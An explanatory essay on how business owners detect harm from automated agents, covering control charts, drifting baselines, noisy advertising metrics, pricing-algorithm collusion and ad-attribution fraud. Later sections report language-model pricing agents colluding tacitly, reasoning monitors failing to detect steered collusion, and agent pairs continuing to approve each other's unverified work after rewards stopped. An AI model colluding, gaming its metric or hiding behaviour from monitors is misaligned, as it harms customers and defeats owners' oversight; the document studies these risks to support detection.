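The chart cuts the average wait to detect the overpaying from 15 weeks to about 10. This modest gain grows if the owner wants fewer false alarms. If the owner will accept only one false alarm in 741 weeks, a single-week trigger has to be set at $70,000, and the overpaying lasts 161 weeks on average before an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart with the same rate of false alarms takes about 29. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports a similar comparison for charts that detect both rises and falls. A Shewhart chart takes 155 periods to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while a cumulative-sum chart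 takes 38 and also gives fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 periods against 2.6, so engineers often run both.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found the same difference when it applied both methods to real records of escalator faults and repairs. By the sixteenth observation, the cumulative sum was high enough to signal a change, even when set to allow only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart never signalled, even when set to allow one in 50.

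No chart is quick when the loss is small enough. Xie and colleagues give a lower limit on the average delay, which holds when false alarms are rare:

shortest possible delay ≈ ln(1 ÷ false-alarm rate) ÷ D

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the change alters the metric's distribution. For a normally distributed metric whose average shifts, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Halving the loss therefore makes the shortest possible delay four times as long. In a simulated example from the same survey, the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be $1,000 a week in the shop. Nobody could spot the change by looking at the data, but a cumulative-sum chart detected it after 60 observations, which would be more than a year of weekly profit figures.

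For the leaked addresses, D is zero and the limit is infinite. The profit figures have the same distribution with the harm as without it, so no analysis of them can detect the harm. This is the main obstacle to catching harms that fall on other people. People who monitor machine-learning models often watch a model's prediction error for signs that the world has changed, and they have the same problem. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) points to "fundamental mathematical obstacles" to finding any change in this way unless it affects the error.

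Refused refunds do affect profit, but they raise it, so a chart that adds up shortfalls spends even more of its time at zero. By the textbook's figures, a second chart that added up gains would detect an extra $10,000 a week in about ten weeks. But the audits it triggered would be upper-tailed, meaning they would follow unusually high profits.

The chart only adds up the profits in the ledger, so if the ledger is false about the cancelled orders, the total is false too.

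### A baseline that follows the decline

So far the owner has known that normal profit is $100,000. In practice, owners usually estimate normal profit from recent results, and many monitoring systems do this automatically. That makes sense for a growing or seasonal business, but a harm can then become part of the baseline.

Suppose the owner sets the trigger $20,000 below the average profit of the previous eight weeks, and the agent's neglect of customers cuts expected profit by $500 every week. The average lags by only about four and a half weeks, so it is never much more than $2,250 above current expected profit. After 100 weeks, expected profit has fallen from $100,000 to $50,000 and the trigger to about $32,000, so the chance of an alarm that week is only about 5%. A trigger fixed at $80,000 would almost certainly have gone off within the first 40 weeks.

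The baseline also absorbs a sudden loss. Eight weeks after the agent starts to overpay by $5,000, every week in the average includes the overpayment, so a profit of $95,000 looks normal. Even a fixed trigger at $80,000 would have had only about a 42% chance of catching the loss by then.

Brillman, Burr and colleagues (2005) measured this effect in *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* by adding simulated outbreaks to a year of real emergency visits at an Albuquerque hospital and trying to detect them. A cumulative-sum test caught 42% of the outbreaks that lasted more than one day. It caught only 20% when the researchers adjusted the baseline to reflect recent errors, because the adjustment treated part of each outbreak as normal. Testing each day separately caught 31% of these longer outbreaks without the adjustment and 25% with it. The daily test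 did best on single-day outbreaks, catching 71% of them, compared with 44% for the cumulative-sum test.

One partial fix is to leave the latest results out of the baseline. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) describes BioSense, a US disease surveillance system that compares each day with a baseline of seven recent days. It skips the two days just before the one being checked, so that the start of an outbreak does not raise the baseline. The shop owner could likewise skip the last month or two. That would help with a sudden loss, but a two-year decline would still lower the baseline, only later.

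A fixed baseline can also mislead, because the business itself may have changed. In the Albuquerque data, respiratory complaints fell by about 20% over the years even though total visits rose, so an old average would have been too high. A shop owner in a shrinking market who kept the $80,000 trigger would get repeated false alarms. Brillman and colleagues accounted for such changes by fitting a trend, a yearly cycle and weekday effects to more than eight years of data. A shop that installed its agent last spring has far less history with it, and if the agent misbehaved from the start, all of that history includes the harm.

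An owner can also monitor more than profit. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds its recommendation system. The researchers planted artificial changes in the table and compared 11 columns at once with a fixed sample from before the change. The best method caught about 80% of the strong changes, with false alarms about 3% of the time. Neither of the two leading methods could reliably detect changes that altered the outcome in fewer than 0.6% of rows. Monitoring extra columns therefore helps detect harms that profit doesn't reflect, as long as the harm shows up in one of the columns and isn't too rare.

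### A metric too noisy to act on

The shop's profit is fairly steady, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the average. Returns on advertising are far noisier. Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) analysed 25 experiments from 2007 to 2011 in which large American retailers and financial firms showed online advertisements to one randomly chosen group of people and not to another. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total. The median campaign reached more than a million people, and every experiment had hundreds of thousands of people in each group.

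Even with samples that large, the estimates were imprecise. For the median campaign, the 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to detect a 10% return. According to the published version of the paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), an informative experiment often requires more than 10 million person-weeks.

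Most people buy nothing in a given fortnight and a few spend a lot, which makes the effect of advertising on sales hard to measure. In a typical case from Lewis and Rao, a campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. To earn a 25% return, the advertisements have to raise sales by $0.35 per person, but average sales are $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75. In an experiment with a million people in each group, the retailer could be fairly sure that the advertisements had some effect, but the confidence interval for the return would run from about −49% to 99%. With 100,000 in each group, the retailer would fail to detect any effect 74% of the time.

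Suppose an owner audits the advertising agent whenever a campaign's measured return is negative. With the median experiment's precision, a campaign that actually earns 10% would trigger an audit about 35% of the time, and one that loses 10% would go unaudited just as often. To make false alarms for the profitable campaign as rare as they are with the shop's $80,000 trigger, the owner would have to hold off on auditing until the measured return fell to about −42%.

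Waiting for more results may not help. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, explain that when an effect fades over time, each extra week of sales data can add more noise than signal. By Lewis and Rao's rule, including another week makes the estimate less reliable if that week's expected effect is less than half the average effect of the previous weeks. If advertising raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the third week is worth including only if its expected effect is above 1.75%.

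Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where a successful campaign can raise sales by a much larger percentage. But their results also came from randomized experiments, which had a holdout group to compare against. An owner who just divides sales by advertising spending gets an estimate that is equally noisy and also biased. In the typical case above, the campaign accounts for about five millionths of the variation in sales between people. If the agent shows the advertisements to people who were even slightly more likely to buy anyway, that difference can easily outweigh the effect of the advertising.

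## Pricing algorithms and harm that raises profit

Refused refunds were an invented example of harm that raises profit. Software that keeps prices too high is a real one.

### How two programs learn to keep prices high

Competing firms normally hold prices down by undercutting each other. They collude when they stop undercutting and share the extra profit. Cartels arrange this by talking, which competition law forbids. In tacit collusion, firms arrive at high prices without communicating, and the law mostly permits it.

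Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn tacit collusion by trial and error. They simulated a market with two firms, each of which let a program choose one of 15 prices in every period. The programs used Q-learning, a basic method in which software comes to repeat the actions that have paid off. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each of its prices, given the two prices of the period before. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 choices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one of them:

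new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate, α, was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor of 0.95 means that the program weighted profit in the next period at 95% of profit now. At first it chose prices at random to learn, and it did so less often over time. Nobody told it to cooperate, it could not communicate with its rival, and it began with no knowledge of the market.

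Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a "profit gain":

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of zero means the firms compete fully, and a gain of one means they price like a single monopolist. The gain averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs. If each unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.93. For every 100 potential customers, each firm earns about $22 at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price. A gain of 0.85 gives each owner about 44% more profit than competition would.

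To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. Suppose both are charging $1.78 and earning about $32 per 100 potential customers. If one drops to $1.58, it earns about $35 in that period. The other program then cuts its own price to about $1.54, the first stays close to that level, and both earn about $25. In most cases they return to the old price within five to seven periods. The program that cut its price first gains about $3 in one period and loses more than that afterwards. The forced cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

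The threat of a price war keeps prices high. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could punish the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level. High prices were harder to sustain with more firms, but the gain was still 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

With this pattern, an owner who audits only after poor results would not look while customers overpay, because profit is high and steady then. Profit falls by more than a fifth during a price war, when customers get their best prices. If the owner audits whenever profit falls 20% below normal, they would open the records during the price war and find that a rival had cut its price and the agent had responded. Replacing the program would also look like a mistake at first. When the researchers matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain initially dropped from 0.85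 to about 0.20, a fall in profit of about 23%.

The records of a profitable week would not help much either. Calvano and colleagues write that the programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". Each price looks sensible by itself. The strategy is visible only in how a program responds to a price cut, so the researchers had to force one.

Critics of such simulations object that the learning is too slow for real markets. With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two partial answers. Profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and a firm could train its program in a simulation, which takes seconds. A program trained that way would still have to adjust to its real rivals. The rematched programs settled in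 less than a tenth of the original time, but even that would take months at one price change every five minutes. The simulation shows that high prices can arise without an instruction to collude, but data from real markets are needed to tell whether they do so in practice.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, so rivals and researchers can follow them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study what happened to stations' margins after pricing software became widely available in 2017. A margin is roughly what a station keeps from each litre after paying for the fuel.

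Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the economists had to infer which ones do. Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the method in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil costs, and how strongly they reacted to local weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the software companies' promotional material.

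Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. An ambitious manager, for example, might both install it and raise prices. To deal with this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a station is more likely to adopt if its brand supports the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

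Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software were simply predicting demand better and charging more when drivers were willing to pay, which is lawful, stations with no rivals nearby should have benefited too. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted it. They also report that in markets where every station had the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise, which looks much like the punishment in the simulation.

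The main weakness is that the economists had to infer which stations had adopted the algorithm. A station's pricing habits can also change because it has a new manager. If such errors were random, they would count some ordinary stations as adopters and make the effect look smaller than it was. A brand that reorganised its pricing in 2017 for some other reason would be a more serious problem, because the economists used brands to predict adoption. Still, it is hard to see why a reorganisation would raise margins only where every competitor had changed too. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 draft, Assad reported an increase in margins of 9% for stations with competitors, and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

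To a station's owner, this would have looked like a modest success that came slowly. Early drafts of the study put the start of the rise at about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. If the larger online shop's average weekly profit rose by the same 15%, from $100,000 to $115,000, the $80,000 trigger would go off about once in 4,300 weeks instead of once in 44. Comparing results with the station across the road would not have helped, since its margin had risen too. Drivers could see little to complain about, because a 40% increase on a margin of 10 cents a litre adds 4 cents to a price of well over a euro. Economists with access to everyone's prices did notice, and their first results appeared in 2020, about three years after the software spread.

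### Rents and groceries

RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily recommendations on what rent to charge. The programs in the simulation used only prices that any competitor could see, but US prosecutors say RealPage's software also used confidential data from competing landlords, which let the landlords raise rents together. Clark and Ershov describe this as hub-and-spoke collusion, in which firms coordinate through a shared supplier instead of talking to one another. Hub-and-spoke collusion is easier to prosecute than tacit collusion because the exchange of data is itself evidence.

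The landlords' own figures gave them no reason to investigate. RealPage advertised that its customers could outperform the market by 3% to 7%. Landlords could also reject any recommendation, so in principle a person approved each rent. But a landlord who saw a recommended rent of $1,850 couldn't tell whose data went into it without asking how the software worked.

Tenants knew that rents were rising, but they could hardly trace an increase to the pricing software, because a housing shortage would also have raised rents. Landlords had been using the software for more than a decade when ProPublica journalists drew wide attention to it in October 2022. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, and the Department of Justice sued in August 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

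The Department of Justice and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. It prohibits the use of competitively sensitive information in RealPage's software to set rents, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). ProPublica reported that RealPage also agreed to stop surveying landlords to collect such information. The company may still train its models on confidential data that are at least a year old, and it accepted a court-appointed monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. The law firm Taft concluded in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

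On March 2, 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to the department's separate agreement with Greystar, a large landlord (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In June a judge approved a $7 million settlement between nine states and another landlord, LivCor (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). An undated report by WSOC-TV in Charlotte, North Carolina, says a judge also approved the RealPage settlement, though it may be describing the proposed judgment. Settlements don't establish how much of the rise in rents was due to the software. The case therefore shows how long a suspected harm can go unexamined, but as evidence of how pricing software affects prices, it is weaker than the petrol study.

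Instacart, the American grocery delivery company, had much better information about the effects of its prices. In 2022 it had bought Eversight, whose software tested prices by showing different ones to different shoppers. The shoppers who see the usual price in such a test serve as the holdout. Instacart told retailers that the tests could raise their sales and margins by a few percent. Those figures may well have been accurate, but they measured only the retailer's gain.

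Each shopper saw only one price and had nothing to compare it with. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, working with the campaign groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, published an experiment in which more than 400 volunteers put the same groceries in their online baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was as much as 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that retailers controlled their own prices and that the tests did not use shoppers' personal data. It ended the tests later that month, about three years after buying the software.

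Wrongdoing is less clear here than with rents. Shops have long tested prices, and some Instacart shoppers paid less than they otherwise would have. But if an owner would have forbidden the practice after learning how customers felt about it, an audit should have revealed it. No fall in profit was going to prompt that audit, and complaints could not prompt it until hundreds of people compared the prices on their screens.

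### An hour at a penny

By contrast, an error that set prices too low was noticed almost at once. On December 12, 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts sellers' prices to keep up with competitors, cut the price of thousands of items on Amazon's British site to one penny for about an hour. Bargain hunters placed orders, and some small businesses reported losses of tens of thousands of pounds. Amazon cancelled many of the orders, but others had already shipped from its warehouses.

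The sellers could see that something was wrong without help from an economist or journalist, because the harm fell on them and was far larger than an ordinary evening's variation in sales. Zillow's losses also revealed that its home-buying business was paying too much for houses, although this took months instead of hours.

Even so, an owner who waited for the weekly profit figure would have learned of the fault on Monday, after the damage was done. A flood of orders alerted sellers that night, but on a dashboard that showed only the number of sales, it would have looked like an exceptionally good evening.

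The comparison with the other three cases is somewhat unfair, because harms that nobody notices never become case studies. The cases that researchers and reporters uncovered may have been easier to detect because prices were public or volunteers could collect them. The delays of three years or more therefore probably understate the typical delay.

### Language models as price setters

Q-learning is an old method, and an owner who delegates pricing today is more likely to use an agent built on a language model. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported the first evidence that such agents can also keep prices high (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*). They told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit and gave them a place to keep notes between rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, while weaker models had difficulty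 doing so. Harmless-looking phrases in the instructions changed how high the prices went.

This result greatly weakens the objection about speed. A language model starts with some knowledge of pricing, so it does not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests whether an owner can prevent collusion by forbidding it. The researchers used the same kind of simulated market as Calvano's team, with a cost of $1 per unit. Two copies of a model set prices for 300 rounds, starting close to the competitive price. Agents that change prices every hour would complete that many rounds in less than two weeks. In some runs, the researchers instructed the agents only to maximise profit. In others, they also told them to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion.

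| Model and instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition, for comparison | $1.47 | 0 |
| Monopoly, for comparison | $1.93 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit | $1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek 7B, maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek 7B, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |

With GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, the added sentence removed the entire profit gain. With a much smaller DeepSeek model, the same sentence raised prices by 14%, to nearly the monopoly level, and profits fell because the model was now pricing badly. The DeepSeek estimates are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large price increase.

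The owner could not have told these two outcomes apart by looking at profit. By the model's own formula, the instruction cut profit by about 9% with GPT-5.4 and about 11% with the DeepSeek model, but customers were better off in the first case and worse off in the second. An owner who judged the instruction by profit would probably delete it in both cases, including the one where it worked. To see the difference, the owner has to look at the prices and know roughly what a competitive price would be.

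Reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough to detect collusion. The researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity while it reasoned to push its behaviour towards competition or collusion. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 at the most competitive setting to 0.78 at the most collusive. Another language model then read the agent's written reasoning and estimated the chance that it was colluding. The average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% across all settings, and a panel of seven models did no better at detecting the change. The experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can change without a detectable change in its written reasoning. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because few owners will ever have an agent altered in this way. The result is still a good reason for an auditor to start with the prices the agent charged.

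Most of these results come from markets with two sellers, and real markets often have more. With a third seller, the DeepSeek model's profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, cites further work by Keppo and colleagues in which adding sellers generally reduced collusion among language models. However, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that random swings in demand of up to 50% did not weaken collusion. Tacit collusion is probably less of a risk for an online shop with dozens of competitors than for one of two petrol stations in a small town. Agents that can message each other can also collude openly, and some have agreed on prices in simulated vending businesses.

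### Collusion that outlasts its reward

An owner who discovers collusion will probably start by removing whatever encouraged it. Cahyono tested whether that works, using a game about checking code rather than pricing. Two agents each examined a piece of code and judged the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the full record of it, but the agents could exchange only messages too short to contain that record, so they were always required to reject. But accepting usually earned more, and pairs of agents learned to accept each other's work.

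Once each agent in a pair had accepted the other's unverified work twice, Cahyono told them that the rewards had stopped. GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted each other's work in 56% of later rounds, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in 100%. Pairs that had never received a reward never did this. Erasing both agents' memory ended the behaviour in every case. If only one agent lost its memory, that agent went back to rejecting, but its partner kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts.

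Collusion is a slightly harsh word for what the agents did at first, since nobody could have followed the rule and also done any useful checking. Cahyono accepts that the agents adapted reasonably at the start, but objects that they carried on after the reason had gone. For an owner, an agent's history matters as well as its current instructions. If a shop rewrites the pricing instructions but leaves the agent its old notes, little may change.

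Nobody has yet shown the same persistence in pricing. Cahyono ran a small test of this with two competing sellers in five simulated markets, and collusion formed in three. The test failed because new agents opened near the highest price customers would pay, above even the monopoly price, instead of pricing competitively. Replacing one of the colluding agents therefore raised prices.

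## Advertising fraud that improves the metric

Colluding pricing software raises the owner's profit at the expense of customers. An advertising supplier that cheats harms the owner, yet still improves the usual metric, sales per advertising dollar. An owner who audits suppliers only when that metric is low will tend to investigate the honest ones.

### How an advertisement gets credit for a sale

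A shop that advertises in several places needs a rule for deciding which advertisement produced a sale. Marketers call this attribution. A common rule, last-click attribution, gives all the credit to the last advertisement the customer clicked before buying. On the web, the evidence of that click is usually a cookie, a small file in the customer's browser. For phone apps, an attribution company tries to match each installation to an earlier click, ideally by the phone's ID number. If no click matches, the installation counts as organic, meaning the customer came without the help of an advertisement.

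Last-click attribution can establish that a click came before a sale, but not that the click caused it. A customer who has already decided to buy may click an advertisement because it is the quickest way to the shop. Dishonest suppliers create false credit of this kind on purpose:

- **Click flooding.** The supplier reports enormous numbers of clicks that nobody made. Some of the people it names will install the app anyway, and the supplier then appears to have had the last click.
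- **Cookie stuffing.** A website puts a shop's tracking cookie in visitors' browsers although they never clicked a link to the shop. If any of them later buy something there, the website collects a commission.

Cruder frauds are easier to notice. If a supplier is paid per click and uses bots to click on the ads, no sales follow, so sales per advertising dollar fall. With click flooding and cookie stuffing, real customers spend real money. They may even be better customers than average, because they came of their own accord.

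Suppose the larger online shop, with its average weekly profit of $100,000, spends $1,000 a week with each of two suppliers.

| | Honest supplier | Cheating supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Sales credited to its advertisements | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Credited sales per advertising dollar | $4 | $12 |
| Sales its advertisements caused | $3,000 | $0 |

If the owner audits any supplier credited with less than $5 in sales per dollar spent, only the honest one gets audited. An agent told to maximise the metric would move the honest supplier's $1,000 to the cheat. If the cheat keeps claiming sales at the same rate, credited sales across the whole budget rise from $8 to $12 per dollar, while real sales fall by $3,000 a week.

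The profit trigger helps little. If a third of each sale is profit, the shop loses $1,000 a week, a tenth of the normal weekly variation, and the average wait for an alarm falls only from 44 weeks to about 35.

### Uber and Fetch

Uber's dispute with its advertising agency, Fetch, is the best-known case of an advertiser discovering that its figures were wrong. Uber hired Fetch, a London firm owned by the Japanese group Dentsu, to get people to install its app. Fetch bought ads from ad networks, smaller companies that placed them on websites and in other apps. Uber paid Fetch $82.5 million between 2015 and March 2017, according to *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch Media for 'fake clicks'* (Parker, 2017).

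Uber relied on Fetch to report which advertisements had led to installations, and according to those reports the campaign was producing a great many. Uber first cut spending because it learned that its advertisements were appearing on Breitbart News, a right-wing site where it did not want them, not because of poor results.

Kevin Frisch, a former Uber manager, later said on a podcast that Uber's chief executive was furious about Breitbart. According to the account transcribed in indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*, Frisch could not work out which network was ignoring the list of banned sites, so he began switching networks off one at a time. Cutting 10% of the spending had no effect on the number of new riders. He then cut $100 million from an annual budget of $150 million, and the number of installations hardly changed.

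Uber's court complaint, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, describes the same pattern. After the company stopped the campaign in March 2017, installations credited to mobile advertising fell sharply, but organic installations "rose by a nearly equal amount". Most of the installations that the reports had credited to advertisements would apparently have happened anyway.

This before-and-after comparison had no holdout, so something else could have kept the total up. But it would have had to offset the cut almost exactly and show up as organic installations, which seems unlikely. The comparison is much weaker as evidence of fraud, because an honest network that showed advertisements to people who were about to install the app would have left the same pattern when Uber switched it off.

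Uber supported its allegations of fraud by checking the networks' claims against other people's records. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* describes several of these checks, as alleged in the lawsuit Uber filed against five networks in June 2019. One network reported 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's ads in a flashlight app that had only 54,735 daily users. Two others said they had bought most of their ad space through exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it knew of no such purchases.

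Uber said it had been diligent and had assigned an internal team to monitor the networks. If Uber's allegations are right, this was difficult because the networks wrote many of the reports the team had to work from.

### How the lawsuits ended

Uber sued the ad agency Fetch in September 2017, seeking at least $40 million (Newcomer, 2017, *Uber sues ad agency for fraudulent adverts placed on Breitbart News*). Uber accused Fetch of billing for fake clicks and taking credit for installations it had nothing to do with. Fetch's founder, James Connelly, called the allegations "unsubstantiated, without merit" and said Uber was trying to draw attention away from its failure to pay suppliers (Marketing-Interactive, *Dentsu-owned Fetch CEO shoots back, says Uber "misconstrued facts"*). Fetch then sued Uber for more than $19 million in unpaid invoices.

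Uber dropped its federal case that December and took its claims to a California state court. A federal judge paused Fetch's suit because it covered the same dispute. According to AdExchanger, Uber withdrew its complaint against Fetch in late 2018. As a result, no court ruled on Uber's central accusation, that the agency had defrauded it.

Phunware of Texas, one of the networks, sued Uber for about $3 million in unpaid bills, and Uber responded with fraud claims of up to $17 million. Uber alleged that click flooding accounted for most of the installations Phunware claimed. It also alleged that Phunware used software to insert the names of respectable apps into its reports, to hide that some of the advertisements had run on pornographic sites (AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*). In an October 2016 email that Uber's lawyers obtained, a Phunware employee told colleagues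 it was time to "spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on".

In August 2020 the judge struck out both Phunware's complaint and its defence. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says the judge did so because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including the logs of where the advertisements ran and the files of an employee who had investigated the fraud. Although this is a serious penalty, it is not a finding at trial that the fraud took place. Two months later the parties settled for $6 million, and all of them denied wrongdoing in Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020). Taptica, one of the five networks in the 2019 suit, also settled. Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2020) reported that Taptica's owner agreed to pay $1.7 million to avoid further legal costs, and that no court had found any wrongdoing.

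Reed Smith also says that an Uber employee raised serious concerns about Phunware in 2016. If so, somebody at Uber was suspicious months before the spending stopped, at a time when the number of credited installations gave the company no reason to act.

### eBay's best affiliates

An affiliate is a website owner who sends customers to a shop in return for a commission on what they buy. In *Affiliate Marketing Abuses* (2012), Benjamin Edelman, an economist who investigates online fraud, pointed out that this arrangement stops some older frauds. Invisible banner advertisements and rooms full of people paid to click earn nothing if the shop pays only for sales. But affiliates then have a reason to claim sales they did not produce.

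eBay's highest-earning affiliate, Shawn Hogan, and its second-highest, Brian Dunning, both went to prison. The FBI and eBay began investigating in 2006, and the cases lasted until 2014. The two men would have looked like eBay's most valuable partners to anyone judging affiliates by credited sales.

Hogan pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received a five-month prison sentence and a $25,000 fine, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*. Small Business Trends (2014) reported that he had received $28 million in fees, which eBay said he had not earned. The guilty plea establishes fraud, but not that the whole $28 million was fraudulent.

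Dunning's case shows how far total commissions can exceed the part treated as fraudulent. He admitted to cookie stuffing from about May 2006 to June 2007, a period in which eBay paid his company around $5.2 million in commissions. For sentencing, prosecutors and Dunning agreed that the fraudulent part was between $200,000 and $400,000, or about 4% to 8% of the total, and he received a fifteen-month sentence (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California). The agreed range may reflect what prosecutors could prove, or what both sides would accept, as much as eBay's actual loss, which could not be determined from click records.

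### Who catches which fraud

Large merchants may have thousands of affiliates they have never met, so somebody has to decide which ones to exclude. Some merchants hire outside specialists to do this, and others give the job to their own marketing staff. Edelman and Brandi (2014) compared the two approaches in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*.

The outside specialists were best at excluding affiliates that clearly broke the rules. Edelman and Brandi attribute this to expertise, which makes sense, since a specialist can learn a trick at one client and recognise it at the next. The merchants' own staff did better with practices that the industry considers borderline but that still hurt the merchant. Edelman and Brandi attribute this to incentives, because employees have more reason to protect the company's money.

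Suppose an outside manager earns a fee that grows with the sales credited to affiliates. Excluding an affiliate with large credited sales then costs the manager money, even if the affiliate caused none of those sales. The manager will probably still exclude an obvious cheat, because the client might find out, but can easily justify keeping a borderline affiliate.

The study did not randomly assign merchants to the two arrangements, so those that kept the work in-house may have differed in other ways. The choice of affiliate network, the company that connects merchants with affiliates, also seems to matter. In *Measuring and Managing Online Affiliate Fraud*, Edelman reports that merchants on Google's network suffered, on average, less than half as much cookie stuffing and unwanted advertising software as merchants on a rival network. Edelman, a frequent critic of Google, called its performance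 here impressive. Google announced in 2013 that it would close the network.

An AI agent that the owner judges by credited sales is in the same position as the outside manager. In the shop's table, dropping the cheating supplier would cut credited sales from $8 per advertising dollar to $4. An agent that rightly dropped the supplier would halve its own score, and the owner might well audit it for that.

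Some advertisers also lack the knowledge to judge the work done for them. Eric Seufert, who writes about mobile advertising, told AdExchanger that companies without marketing expertise hand everything to an agency and "then can't evaluate the agency's work". Seufert had also noticed that ad networks improve their traffic very quickly once a client complains of fraud, which suggests they knew about the problem. A complaint can therefore get one client better traffic without ending the fraud.

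### What eBay's search advertisements earned

Attribution can go wrong even when nobody cheats. eBay also spent heavily on search advertising, paying to appear above the ordinary results when people searched for certain words. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, describes a series of large experiments at eBay that measured what these advertisements achieved.

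They began with brand keywords, searches that include the name "eBay". People who type that name are usually already on their way to the site. The paid link appears above a free link to the same site, and if they click the paid one, eBay pays for the visit and the advertisement gets the credit.

eBay stopped buying these advertisements on the search engine MSN but went on buying them on Google. According to the paper's 2015 supplement, clicks from MSN to eBay were then 5.6% lower than before. An owner might conclude that the advertisements had been bringing in 5.6% of those visitors, but traffic also changes with the season. The economists therefore used clicks from Google, where nothing had changed, to estimate what would have happened on MSN anyway:

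effect of stopping = change in clicks from MSN − change in clicks from Google

If clicks from Google had fallen by 5% over the same weeks, for example, stopping the advertisements would account for a drop of only about 0.6%. Blake and colleagues concluded that the brand advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit. People evidently used the free link when the paid one disappeared.

For other search terms, such as the names of products, eBay switched the advertisements off in some regions of the United States and left them on elsewhere. These advertisements did lead new and infrequent users to buy more. But most of the money went on clicks by frequent users, who would have bought just as much without the advertisements, and the average return was negative. The true returns on search advertising were a fraction of conventional estimates.

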